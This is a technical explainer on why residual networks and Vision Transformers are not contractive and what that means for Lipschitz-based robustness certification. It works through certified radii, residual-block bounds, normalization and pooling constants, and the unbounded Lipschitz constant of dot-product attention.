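# Why ResNets and Vision Transformers are not contractive, and what that means for strict Lipschitz control

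## What does it mean for a network to be contractive, and why does certification care?

Lipschitz-based certification proves that no small change to an input can alter the class a neural network assigns to it. The proof uses the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the network can magnify the distance between two inputs. If this constant is small and the top-scoring class has a clear lead over the runner-up, a short calculation gives a distance within which the prediction cannot change. A contraction is a map that always brings points closer together. Certification needs a slightly weaker condition, that the network never pushes points further apart. The standard image classifiers, residual networks (ResNets) and Vision Transformers, do not meet even this condition.

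The need for proof comes from adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input, often too small to see, computed to make a classifier err. Szegedy, Zaremba, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) found such changes for deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. To look for an explanation, they bounded how much each layer of an ImageNet classifier could magnify a difference between its inputs, and concluded that instability could arise as early as the first convolutional layer.

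Many defences followed, and better attacks broke many of them. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the subject, sorts the remaining defences by what they guarantee. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed examples, often helps but gives no guarantee. Exact verification with a constraint solver can prove robustness, but the problem is NP-complete for common ReLU networks, so it does not scale. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee holds with high probability, but it requires many runs per image. A network with a known Lipschitz constant gives a deterministic guarantee after a single run.

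ResNets and Vision Transformers are both stacks of blocks. A ResNet block takes a vector x, the current representation of the image, and passes it through a short branch g made of convolutions, normalization and a simple nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A skip connection then adds the unchanged x to the result, so the block's output is x + g(x). A Vision Transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. Each of its blocks has two branches in succession, each with its own skip connection. The first is dot-product attention, which mixes the tokens using weights computed from their inner products, and the second is a small network that processes each token separately. In both designs, a final linear layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

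### The basic quantities

The Lipschitz constant of a map f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. The double bars stand for Euclidean (ℓ2) length. The map f(x) = 3x has L = 3, because inputs 0.1 apart give outputs 0.3 apart. A Lipschitz bound is any number that provably does not fall below L, so 5 is a valid, if wasteful, bound for 3x.

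A contraction has L strictly below 1. The sigmoid, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, is one example. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that its Lipschitz constant is 1/4, correcting a published value of 1. The inputs 0 and 1 give outputs of about 0.50 and 0.73, which are 0.23 apart. A nonexpansive, or 1-Lipschitz, map has L at most 1. ReLU is nonexpansive but not a contraction, because it brings −2 and 5 from 7 apart to 5 apart but leaves 2 and 5 unchanged, so they stay 3 apart.

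Papers on certification often say "contractive" when they mean nonexpansive. Szegedy and colleagues use the word for max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window of an image. Raising that value by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, so the change doesn't shrink. Certification doesn't require contraction in the strict sense, but some other fields do. Brau and colleagues mention models of audio circuits that apply a map containing a network repeatedly, which converges only if the whole map is a strict contraction.

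The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer Wx + b is the spectral norm, or largest singular value, of the matrix W. Singular values are the factors by which W stretches or shrinks space along a set of perpendicular directions. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5 triples lengths along one axis and halves them along the other, so its spectral norm is 3. The bias b shifts every output by the same amount, so it doesn't change the distances between outputs.

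The margin is the highest class score minus the second highest. Scores of 4, 3 and 0.5 give a margin of 1.

Two rules turn bounds for individual layers into a bound for the whole network. When one map feeds another, their bounds multiply, so layers with constants 2 and 3 together stretch distances at most sixfold. When a network applies two maps to the same input and adds their outputs, their bounds add, so the same two layers would stretch distances at most fivefold. Multiplying through the whole network gives the product bound, which is always valid but usually far too high for ordinary networks.

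### From a margin to a certified radius

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derived the certificate that most later work uses. Let F(x) be the vector of class scores before any softmax, y the top-scoring class, M its margin, and L a Lipschitz bound for F. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the scores by u = F(x + δ) − F(x), and by the definition of L, ‖u‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

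Before the change, y led any rival class j by at least M. After it, the lead is the old one plus u_y − u_j, so the worst perturbation lowers the score of y and raises that of j. The question is how much of this fits into a score change of length ‖u‖. For any two numbers a and b,

|a| + |b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²),

with equality when a and b are equally large. Taking u_y and u_j for the two numbers,

u_y − u_j ≥ −√2 ‖u‖ ≥ −√2 L ‖δ‖.

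The new lead is therefore at least M − √2 L‖δ‖, and it stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < M / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With M = 1 and L = 1, it is 1/√2, or about 0.71. This matches the length of the smallest change in the scores that closes a gap of 1, which lowers the top score by 0.5 and raises the runner-up by 0.5, for a length of √(0.25 + 0.25). With L = 10, the same margin gives a certified radius of only 0.071.

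The factor √2 covers the worst case for a vector of scores, and sometimes a larger radius can be certified. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that bounds only the layers before the last one. For each rival j, it divides the lead of y over j by that bound times ‖w_y − w_j‖, where w_y and w_j are the rows of the last weight matrix that produce the two scores. The radius is the smallest result. If the rows have length 1 and are perpendicular, their difference has length √2 and the two formulas agree. If the rows are closer together, the second formula gives a larger radius.

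Any proven upper bound can replace the true Lipschitz constant. A bound that is too high only shrinks the certified radius, but a number below the true constant would make the guarantee false. The certificate covers every perturbation inside the radius, including those from attacks not yet invented. It establishes only that the prediction is stable, so an image misclassified with a large margin also gets a large certified radius.

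### Certified robust accuracy and the radii in use

Certified robust accuracy (CRA) at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. If the network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and 60 of those 80 have a large enough certified radius, CRA at ε is 60%. The true share of correct and stable predictions may be higher, since some inputs are robust at ε without being certified.

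The smallest radius usually reported is 36/255, or about 0.14 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Wong and colleagues chose it in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) to give a Euclidean ball roughly the same volume as the set of changes they had been certifying against, which allowed up to 2/255 in every pixel value at once. They multiplied 2/255 by √(d/π), where d is the number of input dimensions. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. The formula gives 36/255 when d is the number of pixels, 1,024, and would give about 63/255 with all 3,072 colour values. The radius is best treated as a convention that makes results comparable. Papers commonly add 72/255 and 108/255, and *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) also includes 255/255, which is 1.

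A radius of 1 is customary in randomized smoothing. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report results at both 36/255 and 1 on ImageNet, the standard large-scale image set, and train a separate network for each because the two radii are so far apart. At 36/255, an attacker can change a single colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step each. At 1, an attacker can change a single value by its full range, or every value of an ImageNet image at the usual 224 × 224 resolution by about two thirds of a step.

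A CRA figure means little without its radius. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Hu and colleagues, a network with layers from the Cayley transform, a formula that produces orthogonal matrices, has 74.6% ordinary accuracy, and one with "almost orthogonal" layers (AOL) has 71.6%. But the AOL network has the higher CRA at a radius of 36/255, 64.0% against 61.4%, and its lead widens at 108/255, to 49.0% against 32.1%.

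### Contraction is not the goal

Dividing every class score by 100 doesn't change the top class. The margin and the Lipschitz constant both drop from 1 to 0.01, so the certified radius, which depends only on their ratio, is still 0.71. The same division turns any network with a Lipschitz constant below 100 into a contraction without changing its robustness.

A large margin does not certify robustness without a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin at the image is 10.2, which would certify a radius of about 7.2 if L were 1, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A valid certified radius cannot extend past the decision boundary, so L must be at least 10.2 / (√2 × 0.07), or roughly 100. The 1-Lipschitz network that they plot beside it has a certified radius of about 0.24 for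 the same image. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) explains that common training losses such as cross-entropy enlarge the margin between scores without necessarily moving the decision boundary further from the input.

A tiny Lipschitz constant is just as uninformative. A function that gives the same scores to every image has L = 0, so no perturbation can change its scores, but its margin is also zero. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that constant functions are the optimum of their training method if the user demands an extremely large radius.

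Researchers nevertheless fix L at 1 for practical reasons. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz bounds gives a bound for the whole network, so that bound stays at 1 however many 1-Lipschitz layers a designer stacks. With a bound of 1.1 per layer, the product reaches about 21 after 32 layers. Fixing L also means that training can enlarge the certificates only by enlarging the margins.

### Why designers preserve distances

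Making every layer a strict contraction can make the certified radius too small. If each of 32 layers multiplies all distances by 0.9, together they leave 0.9³², about 0.034, of any difference between two images, and the margins shrink with the differences. A designer who still certifies with L = 1 then gets a radius about 29 times too small.

In this example, using the product bound of 0.034 restores the full radius. But real layers shrink some directions more than others, and rescaling cannot fix that. For example, a layer that preserves lengths along one axis and halves them along another has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. After 32 such layers, differences along the first axis are intact, while those along the second have shrunk by a factor of more than four billion. If two classes differ mainly along the second axis, almost no difference remains to build a margin from, and the bound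 of 1 cannot be lowered because it is already tight.

Orthogonal layers avoid this loss. A square matrix W is orthogonal when WᵀW is the identity matrix, and all its singular values are then 1. Luo and colleagues give the short proof that it preserves distances:

‖Wx − Wx′‖² = (x − x′)ᵀ WᵀW (x − x′) = ‖x − x′‖².

A quarter turn of the plane, for example, sends (0.3, 0.4) to (−0.4, 0.3), and both have length 0.5. A chain of orthogonal layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so the product bound is exact for the linear part of the network. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of such layers, justifies using them on the grounds that a constant of exactly 1 in almost all directions makes the certificates tighter.

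A classifier can't preserve every difference between its inputs. A matrix with fewer rows than columns must send some differences to zero, as Luo and colleagues also show, and a network that reduces 3,072 pixel values to ten scores has to discard some information. Nonlinearities also merge inputs, but the choice of nonlinearity still matters. ReLU maps every negative number to zero, whereas the absolute value has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. It maps −1 and 1 to the same point, but it preserves the distance between any two numbers of the same sign. Hu and colleagues apply the absolute value to some of the coordinates in each layer.

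Suppose a classifier has two classes and a single score F that is positive for one class and negative for the other. If F is 1-Lipschitz, |F(x)| never exceeds the distance from x to the decision boundary, so |F(x)| is itself a certificate. Ideally, it would equal that distance. Brau and colleagues note that it does so near the boundary if F is smooth and its gradient has length exactly 1 in that region. Where the gradient is shorter, |F(x)| grows more slowly than the distance, so the certificate underestimates it.

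Experiments mostly support the preference for orthogonality. Hu and colleagues report that several kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer, including AOL, become nearly orthogonal when trained for certification, even though they do not enforce orthogonality. But exactly orthogonal layers do not always perform best. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* compared six constructions on certified accuracy, and orthogonal layers had an average rank between 3.3 and 3.5, about the middle. So the argument is strong as a reason to avoid needless shrinkage, but weaker as a reason to make every layer exactly orthogonal.

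### Three ways to fall short

A network can have a Lipschitz constant L above 1 and still be certified. The certified radius is proportional to the margin divided by L, so a network with L = 3 needs three times the margin of a network with L = 1 for the same radius. Stacking blocks with constants above 1, as standard residual networks do, is a bigger problem because the product of the constants grows faster than the margin can.

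A network's Lipschitz constant may also be finite but far below the best available bound. If the true constant is 2 and the best proven bound is 2,000, the certificate is valid, but its radius is a thousand times smaller than it could be. The network may be much more robust than the certificate shows. A tighter analysis could recover the lost radius without changing any weights, but it wouldn't help if the true constant were 2,000.

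Finally, a network may have no finite Lipschitz constant. The function x², for example, stretches distances about 20 times between 10 and 10.1 and about 2,000 times between 1,000 and 1,000.1, and the stretching grows without limit further out. It therefore has no L, and the formula yields no radius, however large the margin. Brau and colleagues observe that every feed-forward network built from standard layers has a finite constant unless it contains attention. The formula therefore always gives an ordinary ResNet with fixed weights some certificate, even if a tiny one, while a Vision Transformer with dot-product attention has no global constant from which to compute one. Restricting the inputs can make the constant finite. Between −1 and 1, for example, x² never more than doubles distances.

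## Why is a residual block not a contraction?

A residual block x + g(x) brings two nearby inputs closer together only if the change in its branch g between them at least partly opposes the change in x, cancelling some of the difference. Nothing cancels if g changes in the same direction as x, at a right angle to it, or not at all.

The Jacobian makes this exact. At a given point, the Jacobian J of the branch is the matrix of its partial derivatives. A tiny input change in direction v, where v has length 1, changes the branch's output in proportion to Jv, and the skip connection contributes v itself. The block's Jacobian is therefore I + J, where I is the identity matrix, and the block magnifies the change by ‖(I + J)v‖. Squaring gives

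‖(I + J)v‖² = 1 + 2vᵀJv + ‖Jv‖².

The block shrinks the change only when

2vᵀJv + ‖Jv‖² < 0.

The block's Lipschitz constant is its largest magnification over all points and directions. A contraction must therefore satisfy this inequality at every point and in every direction, by a fixed margin that keeps the magnification from getting arbitrarily close to 1. For a nonexpansive block, the left-hand side can be zero but never positive.

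Since ‖Jv‖² can't be negative, vᵀJv must be negative. This number measures how much of the branch's response lies along v, so a negative value means that the response points partly against the change. The response also can't be too large. In one dimension, J = −0.5 halves a change, but J = −2.5 turns a change of 1 into −1.5. The one-dimensional inequality holds only when J is between −2 and 0.

When the branch responds at right angles to an input change, adding the response always makes the change longer. Suppose the branch turns every change by 90 degrees and halves it. The input change (1, 0) then produces the response (0, 0.5), so the block's output changes by (1, 0.5), which has length 1.12. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre et al., 2021) compares this with a continuous flow, in which the representation changes gradually instead of block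 by block. Right-angled responses leave distances in the flow unchanged, but a residual block takes a step of finite size, which adds ‖Jv‖² to the squared length of the change.

Ordinary training does not enforce the inequality, because the usual loss depends only on the class scores of the training images and has no term for the sign of vᵀJv. If the random initial weights are as likely to be positive as negative, vᵀJv averages zero while ‖Jv‖² is positive, so a newly initialized block increases squared distances on average. Training can also lower the loss by stretching the differences that separate classes.

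### Directions the branch ignores

Let J be the Jacobian of the residual branch at some point. If Jv = 0 for a nonzero vector v, the Jacobian of the whole block, I + J, maps v to itself. One such direction at one point rules out a contraction, and standard ResNets have very many such directions.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, including a 50-layer version. In that version, a typical early block receives 256 numbers at each image position. The branch reduces them to 64, processes them, and expands the result back to 256. Because the reduction is linear, at least 192 independent input directions at each position have no effect on the branch's output. The skip connection preserves the full length of any difference between inputs along these directions.

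The 34-layer version has no such narrowing, but a ReLU is inactive whenever its input is negative, and small changes to that input then leave its output unchanged. Suppose a layer turns n numbers into n others and one of the ReLUs that follow is inactive. Only n − 1 outputs can then change, so a small change to the original n numbers in some direction has no effect, which is enough to prevent a contraction.

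The design of a residual block also favours maps that are not contractions. Kaiming He and colleagues reasoned that extra layers should at worst do nothing. A residual block does nothing when its branch weights are zero, which makes it the identity map, with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. They also found that the branches of trained networks generally have small responses. Trained blocks therefore tend to stay near the identity, and nothing keeps their Lipschitz constants below 1, as a contraction requires.

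### Bounds from the branch's Lipschitz constant

Nobody can check the Jacobian condition at every point of a large network one by one. The common shortcut replaces the whole branch with one number, its Lipschitz constant K. For two inputs x and x′, the triangle inequality gives

‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + K)‖x − x′‖.

*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk et al., 2018) derives the bound this way and multiplies the bounds for a network's blocks together. The bound for a block never falls below 1, however small K is, so it can't prove that the block is a contraction. It proves that the block is nonexpansive only when K = 0.

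When K is below 1, the same reasoning also limits how far distances can shrink. The branch can cancel at most a share K of any difference, so

‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − K)‖x − x′‖.

With K = 0.5, the block multiplies every distance by something between 0.5 and 1.5.

*Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) uses the lower bound to build ResNets that can run backwards. If K is below 1, two different inputs can't produce the same output, and the inverse of the block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(1 − K). The method recovers a block's input from its output y by starting with a guess x and repeatedly replacing x with y − g(x). For example, if g(x) = 0.5 ReLU(x) and y = 3, starting from 3 gives the guesses 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on, which approach the correct answer, 2. The error halves at each step because the branch is a contraction with Lipschitz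 constant 0.5.

Their paper is likely to cause confusion because it calls g a "contractive residual block". In the terms used here, only the branch g is contractive, not the whole block. The block in the example just given sends 2 to 3 and 4 to 6, so the distance between the two points grows from 2 to 3. Behrmann and colleagues needed the condition to stop the block from mapping different inputs to the same output, whereas certification requires a limit on how much the block can increase distances.

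The branch's Lipschitz constant K also doesn't capture the sign of its response. The branches Kx and −Kx both have constant K, but for K below 1 the first gives a block with constant 1 + K and the second a block with constant 1 − K. An upper bound that depends only on K must cover both cases, so it has to be at least 1 + K. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) likewise remark in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that this bound is hard to improve for a generic branch.

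The bound of 1 + K is probably loose for real branches. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) notes that it is exact only if the direction that the block stretches most keeps its orientation. The paper considers this unlikely, since random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If the branch responded to a unit change in the input with a perpendicular change of length K, the block would magnify the input change by √(1 + K²). For K = 0.5, that is 1.12, while the bound is 1.5. The argument is suggestive at best, because a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst direction and trained weights are not random.

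### Sixteen blocks in one dimension

Two scalar networks show how loose the bound can be. Each has 16 identical blocks, the number of residual blocks in the 34-layer and 50-layer ResNets. Every branch is +0.5 ReLU(x) in one network and −0.5 ReLU(x) in the other, so K = 0.5 in both.

| | Branch +0.5 ReLU(x) | Branch −0.5 ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Block's slope for positive x | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Block's slope for negative x | 1 | 1 |
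| Bound 1 + K for one block | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| True constant of one block | 1.5 | 1 |
| Product bound for 16 blocks | about 657 | about 657 |
| True constant of 16 blocks | about 657 | 1 |

With the plus sign, each block multiplies a positive number by 1.5. After 16 blocks, the inputs 1 and 2 become about 657 and 1,314, so the product bound 1.5¹⁶ is exact. With the minus sign, each block halves a positive number, and the same two inputs end up 0.000015 apart. Negative inputs pass through unchanged, so −1 and −2 stay 1 apart. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 1, and the product bound is about 657 times too large.

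The plus network has a large Lipschitz constant, so no valid analysis can give it a small bound. The minus network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, which could be proved with a method that tracks signs. It still isn't a contraction, because its branches have no effect on negative inputs.

Networks with many dimensions have a further source of slack that can't arise in one dimension. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) studies trained ResNets with 56 and 110 layers by linearizing each block as I + J and multiplying these matrices along a stage of the network. Because successive blocks may stretch different directions most, the product of the matrices can have a much smaller spectral norm than the product of their separate norms.

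The bounds of successive blocks must be multiplied, even though each block contains an addition. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) gives an additive rule: each residual connection adds the constant of its branch to the constant of the network so far. That rule is valid if the branch's constant is measured from the network's input. If the branch's own constant K = 0.5 were used instead, the rule would give 1 + 16 × 0.5 = 9 for the plus network, far below the true constant of 657.

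### Scaling the branches by depth

One way to restrain the growth is to make the branches weaker as the network gets deeper. Suppose each of N branches has a constant of at most c/N, for some fixed number c. Since 1 + t never exceeds eᵗ,

(1 + c/N)ᴺ ≤ eᶜ.

For c = 1, the product bound is 2.64 with 16 blocks and 2.72 with 1,000, and it approaches e as the number of blocks increases.

The scaled network is still not a contraction. If each of the N branches is (c/N)x, the network's Lipschitz constant is exactly (1 + c/N)ᴺ, which is above 1 for any positive c. An input change that doesn't affect any branch's output also keeps its full length at any depth.

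Scaling the branches makes the ‖Jv‖² term negligible in deep networks, but not the 2vᵀJv term. In each block, 2vᵀJv is at most 2c/N and ‖Jv‖² is at most c²/N². Over N blocks, the first can add up to 2c at any depth, while the second adds up to at most c²/N. If every branch responds only at right angles to the change v, the total magnification for c = 1 is at most 1.03 with 16 blocks and 1.0005 with 1,000. Deep networks with weak branches therefore come close to the continuous flow of Meunier and colleagues, in which right-angled responses don't affect the size of the change. Responses along v still accumulate, and only their sign can prevent growth.

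*Residual Alignment* (2024) finds that the largest singular value of the branch Jacobians in trained ResNets scales inversely with depth, but only in roughly the last blocks. These measurements are also taken at particular inputs, so they don't prove a limit of c/N, which would have to hold at all inputs.

### Normalization, shortcuts and pooling

Besides convolutions, ReLUs and skip connections, a real ResNet has other parts that affect its Lipschitz constant. The most important is batch normalization, which follows each convolution in the original design. During training, it rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch. The output for one image then depends on the other images in the batch, so the network isn't yet a fixed function of a single image.

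At test time, as *Batch Normalization* (2015) explains, fixed averages replace the batch statistics, and the layer becomes a fixed affine map, a multiplication followed by a shift. The shift doesn't affect distances. Tsuzuku and colleagues write the multiplier of a channel as

γ / √(σ² + ε),

where γ is a learned scale, σ² is the stored variance, and ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of this multiplier over all channels. A channel with γ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a multiplier of about 10.

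Batch normalization can therefore undo a limit on the convolutions. If a branch has two convolutions of spectral norm 1, each followed by normalization with a gain of 3, the bound is 9 for the branch and 10 for the block. Sixteen such blocks have a product bound of 10¹⁶. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* notes that researchers rarely include the constant of batch normalization when they compute a network's Lipschitz constant. Leaving it out can invalidate a certificate if the gain exceeds 1.

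Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a linear layer and the normalization after it can overestimate their combined constant. Suppose the linear layer multiplies one channel by 0.1 and another by 1, and normalization then multiplies them by 10 and 1. The constants are 1 and 10, so their product is 10, but the two layers together leave every distance unchanged and have a constant of 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues avoid this overestimate by bounding a convolution and its normalization as one linear map. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* also merges normalization into the neighbouring linear layer.

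A few blocks halve the image resolution and increase the number of channels, so their input and output have different shapes and the skip connection can't be the identity. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" (2015) tests two replacements. One keeps every second position in each direction and fills the new channels with zeros, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The other applies a learned linear map at the positions it keeps. If this map has constant S, including any normalization, the bound for the block becomes S + K, where K is the constant of the residual branch. S can be above or below 1.

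The original blocks also apply a ReLU after the addition. ReLU is nonexpansive, so the bound 1 + K still holds, and the true constant can be smaller. In the scalar example with the branch −0.5 ReLU(x), a final ReLU sends all negative inputs to zero and turns the block into a contraction with constant 0.5. But this depends on the branch being constant on exactly the inputs that the final ReLU sends to zero. At any input where all coordinates of x + g(x) are positive, the final ReLU changes nothing, and the Jacobian condition still applies.

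The max pooling layer near the start of an ImageNet ResNet has a Lipschitz constant of 2 in Euclidean distance. Gouk and colleagues give max pooling a constant of 1, which is correct when the windows do not overlap. The ResNet's 3 × 3 windows move two positions at a time, so one position can belong to four of them. If it holds the largest value in all four, raising it by 0.1 raises four outputs by 0.1 each, and the output moves by √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. Since no position belongs to more than four windows, the squared distance grows at most fourfold, and the constant cannot be larger than 2.

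The average pooling near the end of the network is a contraction. In the standard ImageNet networks, it averages 49 positions per channel. The worst case is a difference of 1 at all 49 positions, which has length 7 and changes the average by 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/7.

Each of these parts has a finite Lipschitz constant once training ends, so the whole ResNet does too. In batch normalization, ε keeps the constant finite even when a channel has zero variance.

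### Why designers keep the skip connection

Removing the skip connection would remove the 1 from 1 + K, but also the feature that made very deep networks practical. In the 2015 experiments on ImageNet, increasing the depth from 18 to 34 layers raised the validation error of a plain network without skip connections from 27.94% to 28.54%. With skip connections, the same increase in depth lowered the error from 27.88% to 25.03%. The deeper plain network also had a higher training error than the shallower one, so overfitting can't explain its higher validation error.

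*Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He et al., 2016) gives an explanation based on gradients, the derivatives of the loss that training uses to adjust the weights. If nothing follows the addition, the output of a stack of blocks equals its input plus the sum of all the branch outputs. The gradient at an early block then includes the gradient at the last block as a separate term, not multiplied by any weights. Training can therefore adjust the early layers even when the branch weights are tiny.

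This explanation may be incomplete, and it is less well established than the benefit of the skip connection. In 2015 the same researchers found healthy gradients in their plain networks, which used batch normalization, and concluded that vanishing gradients were unlikely to be why those networks were hard to train. They suspected very slow convergence instead.

A less drastic remedy is to keep the skip connection but shrink it. If the branch is nonexpansive, the average (x + g(x))/2 is nonexpansive too. But every block halves the component of x in any direction that the branch ignores, and also halves the part of the gradient that travels along the skip connections. The 2016 paper tested this on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer ResNet, which has 54 blocks. After 54 halvings, that part of the gradient is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of its original size.

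The standard network had a test error of 6.61%. Halving both the skip connection and the branch raised it to 12.35%, and halving only the skip connection raised it above 20%, which the paper counts as a failure. Replacing the identity with a learned linear map gave 12.22%, although the map could have learned to be the identity. Training error rose as well, so the changes made the networks harder to optimize. The branches had no limit on K, so these figures show how much weakening the skip connection raises the error, not how accurate a network trained for certification would be.

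Contraction makes a deep network harder to train because a stack of contractions shrinks gradients just as it shrinks the differences between images. Gradients travel backwards through the transpose of I + J, which has the same singular values as I + J. With 54 blocks that each shrink every difference to at most 0.9 of its length, at most 0.9⁵⁴, or about 0.3%, of the gradient at the last block reaches the first. The more useful goal is therefore a branch that opposes changes just enough to prevent stretching. Murari and colleagues describe one form of branch that does this by design.

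## Why does attention have no global Lipschitz constant?

The bound 1 + K on a residual block's Lipschitz constant requires the branch to have a finite Lipschitz constant K. Every convolutional branch has one, but a dot-product attention branch does not, because its sensitivity to one token depends on the distance between tokens, and the attention formula does not limit that distance.

A single attention head takes n tokens x₁, …, xₙ and returns n new vectors. Its three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The score of token j for token i is the inner product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of their dimension k:

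s_ij = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ(W_K x_j) / √k = x_jᵀ A x_i, where A = W_Kᵀ W_Q / √k.

A softmax turns the scores for token i into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values under these weights:

P_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il)

f_i = Σ_j P_ij W_V x_j

Attention has no global Lipschitz constant because it multiplies tokens by tokens to compute the scores, then multiplies the tokens again by the resulting weights. Doubling every token therefore quadruples every score. Neither the averaging nor the softmax causes the problem by itself. An average is never longer than the longest value that goes into it, and the softmax is a contraction. Luo and colleagues prove that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2, where earlier literature gave 1.

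### The theorem and its proof

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that single-head and multi-head dot-product attention are not Lipschitz. Theorem 3.1 covers every p-norm with p from 1 to infinity, including the Euclidean norm. It assumes that the weight matrices are nonzero and that the tokens can be any vectors. The proof also needs A to be nonzero, because otherwise all scores are zero and attention is a plain average, which is linear and therefore Lipschitz. It also needs at least two tokens, since a single token always has weight 1.

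The argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number, W_V is 1 and A is a number a. The derivative of output i with respect to its own token is then

∂f_i/∂x_i = P_ii + a·Var_i + a·x_i·P_ii·(x_i − f_i).

Var_i is the variance of the tokens under the weights P_i1, …, P_in. The first term is the direct effect of moving a token that is part of the average. The other two come from the change in the weights.

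Now set x_i = 0. Every score for token i is then zero, whatever the other tokens are, so all its weights equal 1/n. The last term vanishes, leaving

∂f_i/∂x_i = 1/n + a·Var,

where Var is the ordinary variance of the n tokens. Moving the other tokens further apart makes this variance as large as one likes. A Lipschitz constant can't be smaller than the size of the derivative at any point, so no finite constant exists. For tokens with many coordinates, a covariance matrix multiplied by A takes the place of a·Var, and the same choice x_i = 0 makes its entries unbounded.

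### Two tokens

Take two tokens, 0 and t. Their mean is t/2 and their variance is t²/4, so the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is

1/2 + a t²/4.

For a = 1, this is 25.5 at t = 10 and 2,500.5 at t = 100.

One factor of t comes from the scores. If the first token moves from 0 to a small number h, its score for the second token becomes h·t, so the weights shift at a rate proportional to t. The other comes from the weighted average, because shifting weight between two tokens that are t apart moves the output in proportion to t.

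A change of finite size shows the same effect. At t = 100, the first output is 50, halfway between the tokens. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 raises its weight on the second token from 0.5 to about 0.73, and the output rises to about 73.1. The output therefore changes by about 23.1, more than 2,300 times the change in the input.

The sensitive region is narrow. Once the first token reaches 0.1, nearly all its attention weight is on the second token, and the derivative has fallen to about 0.46. Random testing could easily miss this region, but a certificate has to cover it.

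Adding learned bias vectors to the queries and keys, as some transformers do, doesn't give attention a global Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues point out that if W_Q has full rank, some token cancels the query bias, and its attention weights are again uniform. A key bias has no effect, because it adds the same amount to all of a given token's scores, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

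Multiplying attention by a small number c doesn't make it Lipschitz either, since c times an unbounded derivative is still unbounded. Kim and colleagues tested this on the block x + c·f(x), where f is attention, using an iteration that recovers the block's input from its output when c·f is a contraction. They set one of 64 tokens to zero and drew the others at random. The iteration failed to recover the inputs for c between 0.5 and 0.9, and it also failed with trained weights.

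### Bounds for tokens of limited length

The proof needs tokens that can move arbitrarily far apart. If every token stays within a ball of radius R around zero, the variance is at most R² and attention has a finite constant on that ball. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derive the bound

√3 ‖W_V‖ √(‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n),

where ‖W_V‖ and ‖A‖ are spectral norms. Their theorem has 4n + 1 in place of n + 1, but their proof gives the smaller number. When ‖A‖R² is large, the bound grows roughly as R²√n. For the two tokens 0 and 10 with a = 1, it is about 300, while the derivative found above is 25.5.

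Castin and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't depend on the number of tokens, based on earlier calculations by Geshkovski and co-authors:

‖W_V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²).

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) restates this bound as a way round the first one, which diverges as the number of tokens grows. For images, the exponential is usually a much higher price than the square root. A 224 × 224 image cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives 196 tokens. With ‖W_V‖ = 1, the two bounds are:

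| ‖A‖R² | Bound for 196 tokens | Bound for any number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 30 |
| 10 | 244 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 2,431 | 2 × 10⁸⁹ |

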